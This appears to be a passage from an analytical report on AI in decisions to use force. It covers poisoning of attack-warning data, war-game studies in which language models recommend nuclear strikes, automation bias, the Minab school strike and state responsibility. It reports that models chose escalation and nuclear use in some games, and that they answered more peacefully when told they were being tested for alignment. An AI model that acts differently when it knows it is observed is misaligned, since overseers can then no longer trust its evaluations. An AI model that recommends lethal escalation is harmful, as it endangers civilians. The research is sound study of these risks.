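Poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data a system learns from. An intruder could change the labels on old satellite images so that the system learned to mistake a particular missile launcher for a lorry. An adversary could also poison the data without breaking into anything. If B held a large exercise on A's border every spring and always sent its troops home, a system trained on those years would learn that such movements were harmless. B could then use the next exercise to hide an invasion.

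There seems to be no public case of a state poisoning the training data of another state's attack-warning system, but such an operation would probably stay secret. Ordinary testing might not reveal the corruption. A hidden flaw that affects only one type of launcher would barely change the system's average accuracy. If the test data came from the same corrupted archive, the system would pass by repeating the archive's errors.

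Independent evidence is the best defence, as it was at NORAD. An adversary would have to plant consistent false evidence in satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from human sources, which is harder than planting it in one of them. But these checks work best on physical facts, such as whether missiles have left their base. Several sources might show that B's launchers had moved, but A's leader would still have to judge whether B meant to use them.

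## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A government with a good forecast still has to decide how to respond, and it might ask a language model for a recommendation. Most of the evidence on what models recommend comes from simulated crises. Researchers give a model a scenario and a list of possible actions, and record how often it chooses force. Depending on the test, the model either advises a leader or plays one. The results vary widely, largely because researchers set up the tests differently.

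### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one model at a time in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each model played ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one following an invasion and one following a cyber-attack.

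The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base.

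One of GPT-3.5's attacks resembled preventive force. Playing a country called Red, it launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had recently acquired nuclear weapons. The reasoning printed by Rivera and colleagues mentions the threat from those weapons and Red's dominance of the region, but no sign that Purple was about to attack.

No people played this game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, playing 80 games in each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often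 as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9.

Some of the differences favoured restraint. In the first of the game's two moves, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) oversimplifies the study when it summarises it as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people.

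Lamparth and colleagues also found that when a model wrote out a discussion between team members, the members agreed with one another too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. A government that asked one of these models to simulate a debate about a strike would have got little real disagreement.

### Rival leaders with nuclear weapons

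Payne's own experiment used much newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which could differ from the one they announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

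Tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near the battlefield, featured in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents caused by the simulation, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

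Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The number of games is small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

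In the invented case, State A's warning that B would attack within 60 days included a deadline. A briefing that called this the last chance to act might also influence the advice. In the games about a rising power and a declining one, Payne found that the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted. But at least some of the prompts included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their prompts.

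Models could also recognise when fear was driving a crisis. In a scenario about the fear of a first strike, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Wheeler and Holmes hope AI could give leaders this kind of insight. In another game, however, Claude described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, reasoning that backing down would encourage its rivals.

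Payne's games had winners and losers, which gave the models a reason to escalate. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models chose the riskiest option, "escalate", only once in more than 700 decisions across three international scenarios. They took more risks when the prompt described the situation in terms of losses instead of gains, but mostly by matching the other side's move.

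### Choosing advice from a list

Benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models, test them in a role closer to an adviser's. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models tested. Models often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

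Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

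In another 25 scenarios, the models recommended how strongly a state should intervene against another country's nuclear programme, a choice similar to the one Israel faced over Iran. Although each prompt included a sentence describing an existential threat, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the most forceful of the three options in only 9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in under 1 per cent. Claude recommended no intervention 48 per cent of the time. The models showed little tendency to recommend preventive force in these answers, but choosing between three broad levels of intervention is much cruder than deciding whether to bomb a particular site.

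Touchent (2026) found a very different result in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and on whether Alpha was winning. The same model had recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

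GPT-5.2's tendency to escalate therefore depends on the scenario, so a government could not look up a single measure of it before buying the model. It recommended a launch when the game rewarded winning and left out the harm to people, but very rarely did so in scenarios that experts had written to have no obvious answer. These results offer some reassurance about ordinary policy questions, but they also support Renic's warning that much depends on how "success" is defined.

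### What changes the recommendation

Touchent's main finding was that language could affect whether a model recommended a launch. When Alpha was already winning and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 per cent when the model was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

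One sentence in the prompt can also make a model appear more peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Each model judged every combination ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

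The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. It also changed their apparent priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, not because they all gave more weight to civilians. A defence ministry that told a model its values were being tested could therefore get more cautious answers than its analysts would get later.

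The war in Chupilkin's scenario was meant to make another government change its policy. The UN Charter forbids such a war however likely it is to succeed, so a model that applied the law would have answered 0 every time. Chupilkin did not ask about legality, and a model might answer differently if asked. But an analyst who asks only whether a war is worth fighting cannot assume that the model will mention the law unprompted.

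Models' advice also varies with the country they are advising. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. In the earlier foreign policy benchmark, models gave more escalatory advice for the United States than for China or Russia, so the direction of the effect depends on the test. The differences may reflect states' policies rather than bias. Some answers for China, for example, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a government should know whether a model is responding to the intelligence or to the names in it, and it could find out by running the same file with the names changed.

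By comparison, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a modest effect, raising the rate of nuclear recommendations by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

The list of options can also distort a model's advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives that models suggested often combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original lists also left out private messages to the other side, consultation with allies and requests for more information, which a state would normally consider before concluding that force was necessary. Without such options, a model could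 recommend a strike that it would not have recommended if it had been free to suggest something else.

### Asking the same question twice

A model may give different advice when it receives the same prompt again. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but found that their order had only a small effect overall.

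*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let five models answer in their own words and still found substantial inconsistency in all of them, beyond what differences in phrasing would explain. The answers varied less when the question was about a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible ways to respond. That would be a reason to ask a model a narrow question, such as how B would probably react to a public accusation, instead of what A should do.

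Because a model's answers vary between runs, an adviser can repeat a question until the model gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a strike in 30 per cent of runs, an adviser who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike, and could show the leader only that one. A government could prevent this by recording every run and reporting all the results, for example that six answers out of 20 favoured a strike.

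Running a model repeatedly would not correct an error that appears in every run. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

### How people play the same games

A model that escalates may only be doing what people would do in its place. Payne, Jensen and colleagues, Touchent and Chupilkin had no human players for comparison. Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the fact that no state has used them since 1945. But real leaders, unlike players in a game, know that people will die. A comparison with people playing the same game would be fairer.

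Like the study by Lamparth and colleagues, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people. The six models included ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the people were groups of students at American universities. Three of the four simulations were about international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices were in the middle of the range, and some models escalated more sharply. All the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation.

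The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that the models chose without the results of the first round. The students discussed those results before they chose again, whereas the published prompt asked each model for both rounds in a single answer. The students were also not national leaders, and another group of students might have disagreed with them as often as the models did.

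Older research gives some reason for concern. Lamparth and colleagues cite early American military war games in which computer models replaced human players. Play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons. Those programs were very different from current language models, so they are weak evidence about today's systems. The two direct comparisons do not show that language models are generally more warlike than people, and neither tested the decision to strike first in response to a warning of attack.

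### From a game to a real warning

A model playing a leader has a goal, such as winning territory, and usually has to act on every turn. An analyst might instead ask a model whether the intelligence shows an imminent attack, or whether anything short of force could stop it. None of these experiments included those questions. A model could play an aggressive leader convincingly and still answer a legal question carefully, just as a lawyer could play a reckless president in a war game.

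*The Prompt War* has the closest scenario, in which models decide as the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Intelligence services warn that a country under sanctions since a war 12 years earlier may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, and more than 200,000 troops are waiting near its border. The scenario strongly resembles Iraq in 2003. It is labelled "preemptive war", although the warning is about weapons, not a coming attack. Models could point out this mismatch, but they were asked whether to invade.

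A more useful test would give models and experienced officials the same intelligence files, some from crises that led to an attack and some from crises that did not. Both groups would say whether an attack was imminent, what alternatives remained and what further information they needed. Researchers could then repeat each question with different wording, names and deadlines, and compare how much the models' answers changed with how much the officials' did. They would also need to use current models. The newest models tested in a comparable way seem to be those in Chupilkin's study from September 2026.

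## Whether the person who approves really decides

The experiments on simulated crises measured what language models recommend. A leader can reject the recommendation, and supporters of AI advice rely on this as a safeguard. But a leader who authorises a strike after reading one number from the software may have added no judgement of their own.

### What a real decision requires

Human authorisation works as a check only if the leader who gives it would refuse at least some wrong recommendations. To do that, the leader needs time to examine the warning, an understanding of the evidence behind it, and some information from outside the system to check it against. The leader must also be free in practice to refuse. A legal power to refuse is of little use if officials would treat refusal as negligence, or if generals have already moved their forces and say it is too late to stop.

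Meeting some of these conditions doesn't make up for missing the others. A month to think is of little use to a leader whose advisers all repeat the same estimate, and even the best explanation won't help if there is only a minute to read it. In the invented case, State A's leader had the authority to refuse and may have had weeks to decide, since the system predicted an attack within 60 days, but had no way to tell whether the 90 per cent figure was right.

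### What an explanation has to contain

Deeks and colleagues use almost the same example, a machine that reports a 90 per cent chance of attack and nothing else. They warn that people may act on such a percentage without understanding where it came from. A bare figure is also hard to combine with anything else the leader knows, such as a private promise from B's foreign minister, because the leader can't tell whether the system has already taken that into account.

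Deeks and colleagues suggest that a system should show the information behind its estimate, such as the adversary's past behaviour in similar circumstances, its weapons stockpiles and satellite images of troop movements. Leaders could then add what they know and notice what is missing. A's system might have reported that B had moved missile launchers and called up reservists, that B had done both before an exercise two years earlier, and that nobody had intercepted an order to attack. It might also have shown that the estimate would fall from 90 to 55 per cent without one unconfirmed satellite image. In the earlier example, striking first did less expected harm only if the chance of attack was above 60 per cent, so A's leader would have known that the case for striking first depended on that image and could have asked analysts to check it.

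Such explanations are hard to produce. In a neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, even the developers may not know how much weight the system gave to troop movements and how much to social media chatter. Language models can write out reasons, but these may not be the ones that produced the answer. Analysts can test an explanation by removing a piece of evidence and running the system again. If the explanation is that the satellite image was decisive, but the estimate stays at 90 per cent without it, the explanation is wrong.

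Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) warn in *What is Human in Judgment?* that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also make people trust a system too much, especially people who know little about AI. According to the research they cite, the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and check it themselves.

### Experiments on following machine advice

Psychologists study two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should have raised doubts. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

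*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

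Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more. Many senior officials probably have moderate knowledge. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also less certain, because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 answered both of the factual questions correctly.

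*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

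When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Participants who kept their original answer had been more confident in it than those who changed theirs.

These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The task also made the advice unusually hard to reject, because participants could check the robot only against their memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and they never learned who had been right. A leader judging a rival's intentions could be in a similar position, because no satellite image can settle the question and the leader may never find out whether the warning was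 correct.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Thinking first may not be enough, because their participants had as long as they liked to commit to an answer, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. They might have resisted more if they could have looked for further evidence.

### Cadets and senior officers

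Military training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task.

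The cadets also made better use of information about the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain this, but the experiment could not show it. The civilians had also taken the test earlier, in 2022, when people had less experience of AI.

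Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

Rejecting a correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

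Cadets are far junior to the people who advise presidents. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The survey varied several features of an AI system for strategic decisions, and officers trusted the system more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when it came with some human control and international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the officers only reported which systems they would trust, and the survey did not test whether they would notice when a system they trusted was wrong.

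People may also be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice than of its facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant found the AI adviser "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". This scepticism offers limited protection. A leader who ignores a system's opinion on whether a war is justified, but accepts its estimate that an attack is almost certain, may make the same decision as one who accepts both.

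Shereshevsky's experiment on approving strikes found no automation bias, which also suggests that deference is not inevitable. But deference may grow as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 per cent of its recommendations and its users catch half of the errors, while a better system is wrong in 2 per cent and its users catch only a tenth. The better system leaves fewer uncaught errors, 1.8 per cent of recommendations against 5 per cent, but human approval contributes very little to that result.

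### Arkhipov and Petrov

The case of the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov shows how human judgement can stop a catastrophe. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. This account relies heavily on one crew member's later recollections, and historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

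The B-59 case shows the value of a second person who can object, although no computer was advising the crew. Arkhipov knew little that the captain didn't, but he was senior enough for the captain to listen to him.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to judge a false warning from the Oko system that five American missiles had been launched. He had very little time, but his knowledge of nuclear strategy gave him a reason to doubt the warning. Arab News recounts that he reasoned a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Passing the warning on would have been easier, and he later said that if he had done so, "nobody would have said a word against it".

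Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike, but nobody can know whether he did, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. These cases are also famous because the officers were right to hold back. An officer who used Petrov's reasoning to dismiss the first five missiles of a real attack would have made a catastrophic mistake. The cases show that people can resist a false alarm, even under great pressure, but not how often they will.

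### Iraq in 2003

The leaders who decided to invade Iraq in 2003 had months to deliberate, several intelligence agencies and large staffs, but they still relied on a false belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The US State Department's intelligence bureau did not think there was a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Other agencies treated some aluminium tubes as evidence that it was, but experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that analysts had suffered from groupthink, reinforcing a shared assumption instead of testing it, and had treated ambiguous evidence as proof.

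Leaders' aims also influenced how they used the intelligence. A Pentagon policy office produced its own assessments, which described closer links between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies had found. Douglas Feith, who ran the office, said it was healthy to criticise the CIA's intelligence. Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration already preferred. Britain's official inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified.

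An AI system might have helped by showing how much of the case for invading Iraq depended on a few weak sources. For example, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball. But a system working from the same reports could have repeated their errors, and a government that wanted war could have quoted its estimate and left out the doubts. Human leaders made the decision to invade. They had the time and authority to refuse, but they did not test the case for war properly.

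### Approval at speed in the 2026 Iran war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the United States' war with Iran, which began in February 2026. To make decisions at that speed, they used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

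Automated legal drafting could weaken human approval as much as speed does. An officer who has to write the justification for a strike must look for supporting facts and may discover that some are missing. If software supplies the finished argument, the officer has to look for what it left out.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI tools, which he said cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". His statement establishes who had the authority to approve strikes, but not how long anyone spent on each one or what they checked.

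An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure would be right only if one team had considered every target in turn during those 24 hours. Many people could have worked at once, and planners may have approved some targets long before the war, so the real time per target could have been much longer.

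The article also describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander could study a list of ten targets for hours without learning that the system had ranked a better alternative eleventh. The same could happen before a war if software left a diplomatic option off the list given to a leader.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target from the Lavender system were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made an important decision before any target appeared on a screen.

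On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is consistent with the reports from the Iran war, but it does not measure how often approval failed.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of it. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, and the school had its own website.

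The target database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, so the people preparing the attack kept using the old classification.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays what officials told Bloomberg about the findings. They said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, and some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its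 flaws, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

AI's exact role in the Minab strike is still uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Military Times reported that former military officials had already blamed humans and outdated data. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school and attacked it on its own.

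If the officials' account is right, a person could have approved every step and still not have made an informed decision. The staff expected the software to catch outdated intelligence, but its maker said it was not meant to do that. An approver who saw only the database entry had no independent information to check it against, so studying it for longer would not have revealed the mistake. A recent satellite image or the school's website could have.

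### From choosing targets to starting a war

A leader deciding whether to start a war makes one decision, not hundreds in a day, and usually has much longer to consider it. The pressure that officials described at Minab would rarely apply unless a warning suggested that missiles were about to launch or were already in the air. Rates of automation bias from tasks that last a few seconds are therefore weak evidence of how often a president would accept a wrong warning.

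The problem of shared bad information applies more readily to threat assessment. An outdated classification like the one at Minab could enter an assessment as it entered the target list, and it might be harder to detect there because the leader would see only the overall estimate.

When there is more time to decide, groupthink could do more damage than haste. Suppose A's leader has five advisers, each with a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether B will attack. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five adopt the answer of the same system, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, they will be no more accurate than one adviser, but the leader might still find five matching opinions more convincing.

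Some governments already try to encourage disagreement. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued guidance in 2018, after the country's Iraq inquiry, asking staff to question plans and seek outside views. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "red team", a group that argues against a plan to find its weaknesses. This could help if the AI searched for evidence that the first system had missed. It might just produce better-written objections if it worked from the same reports. The simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment also agreed with one another too readily.

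A leader could also ask advisers to record their own estimates before seeing the system's, and require them to explain any later change. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that this would not stop advisers from deferring to the system, but the leader could see when several of them had abandoned their own estimates for the system's. Staff who had not worked on the original assessment could check the most important evidence at its source.

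Even a well-informed leader may find it hard to reject a warning, for fear that it will turn out to be right. Deeks and colleagues expect this fear to make leaders defer more to AI systems when deciding whether to use force. Kahn and colleagues add that an institution can cause the same problem by telling its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies.

A government could partly measure whether its officials really decide by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many they reject. The exercises would also have to include accurate warnings of simulated attacks, since an official who rejected everything would otherwise pass. Such exercises could show whether officials look for independent evidence and whether their superiors listen to objections, but they could not fully reproduce the fear of ignoring a warning that might be true.

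## Whether a state's responsibility depends on who decided

A leader who approves a strike without properly judging the warning still commits the state to that strike. If the warning was false, the state may have broken international law and owe the victim reparation. Its responsibility depends very little on whether a person or a machine made the decision. It may depend on how carefully the state checked its facts, although lawyers disagree about that.

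### Why the source of the decision seems irrelevant

In the 2026 volume of International Law Studies, Katie Johnston argues that AI makes no significant difference to whether an armed attack has taken place, even when a fully autonomous system starts it. An armed attack is defined by the scale and effects of the force, and using AI to make the decision does not change these. The attacker's intention and fault are not part of the definition, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine made the decision, or whether either was mistaken. Johnston contrasts this with the law on how to fight, where the way people reach decisions does matter.

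Her position is easiest to defend from the victim's side. Suppose 50 missiles hit State B's air bases. B has the same casualties and need to defend itself whether State A's leader chose to attack, signed a recommendation without reading it, or had nothing to do with a launch that software began. If B's right of self-defence depended on a human in A having decided to attack, A could weaken that right by handing the decision to software. B would also have to find out how A had decided before B could lawfully respond, and states seldom disclose this.

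Likewise, if A's software reports that B is attacking, neither the report nor a leader's agreement with it makes that true.

Johnston accepts that new weapons technology raises questions about the meaning of "imminence". But she expects other rules, especially those on attribution, which determine whose acts count as the state's, to settle many of AI's legal effects. She thinks the standards in the law on the resort to force should not change first.

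Her argument shows that B has suffered an armed attack even if A's decision was a mistake. It leaves open whether A can escape responsibility because it wrongly believed that B was about to attack.

### Whose act it is

Attribution usually starts from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under them, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when those organs exceed their authority. If one of A's generals acted on the warning without the leader's permission, the strike would still be A's act. Authorisation by the right person may matter under A's constitution, but A's international responsibility doesn't depend on it.

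In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) applies the same approach to weapons that select their own targets. She considers it unquestionable that what these weapons do is attributable to the state whose forces use them, including strikes the user did not intend. Otherwise, she warns, it could become impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war. Pacholska also argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, although it can complicate the responsibility of individuals.

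In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state can act only through human beings, so its responsibility requires some human conduct that can be attributed to it. Formal supervision by an operator who cannot influence the outcome may not count as such conduct. But people also chose to develop, buy and deploy the system, and Boutin thinks the harm can always be traced back to choices like these. For example, a ministry that deployed a system without checking its reliability could have contributed directly to a later breach.

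This disagreement is mostly about which human act makes the state responsible. In the invented case, A's leader ordered the strike and could have refused, so the strike is A's act on any of these views.

### Force that nobody intended

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaches Article 2(4) if its AI system uses force that nobody intended. Most specialists say that a breach requires intention, and those who have examined what must be intended generally require an intention to use force against the particular state that suffers it. On that view, a state would not breach Article 2(4) if it aimed at one country and hit another by mistake. Buchan argues that responsibility is objective, so a state that causes the force is in breach whether or not it was at fault.

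Both sides cite the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The aircraft's crew had outdated maps. Supporters of the intention requirement point out that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China said the United States had "attacked" the embassy and broken international law, "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the UN Charter. Buchan's reading is plausible, but the incident is weak evidence because none of the three states named Article 2(4).

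Buchan's more recent evidence is stronger. Many states have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and he finds none that makes intention or negligence a condition of breaching the ban. Australia and New Zealand, for example, count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". An objective rule is also more practical, because it is hard to prove what a state intended. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) adds that the opacity of AI systems can make it impossible to establish anyone's state of mind.

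Buchan holds a state responsible only if it caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct and that a reasonable state could have foreseen it. If state A flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and it crashes on a village in state B, A has caused the harm, but not if the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down.

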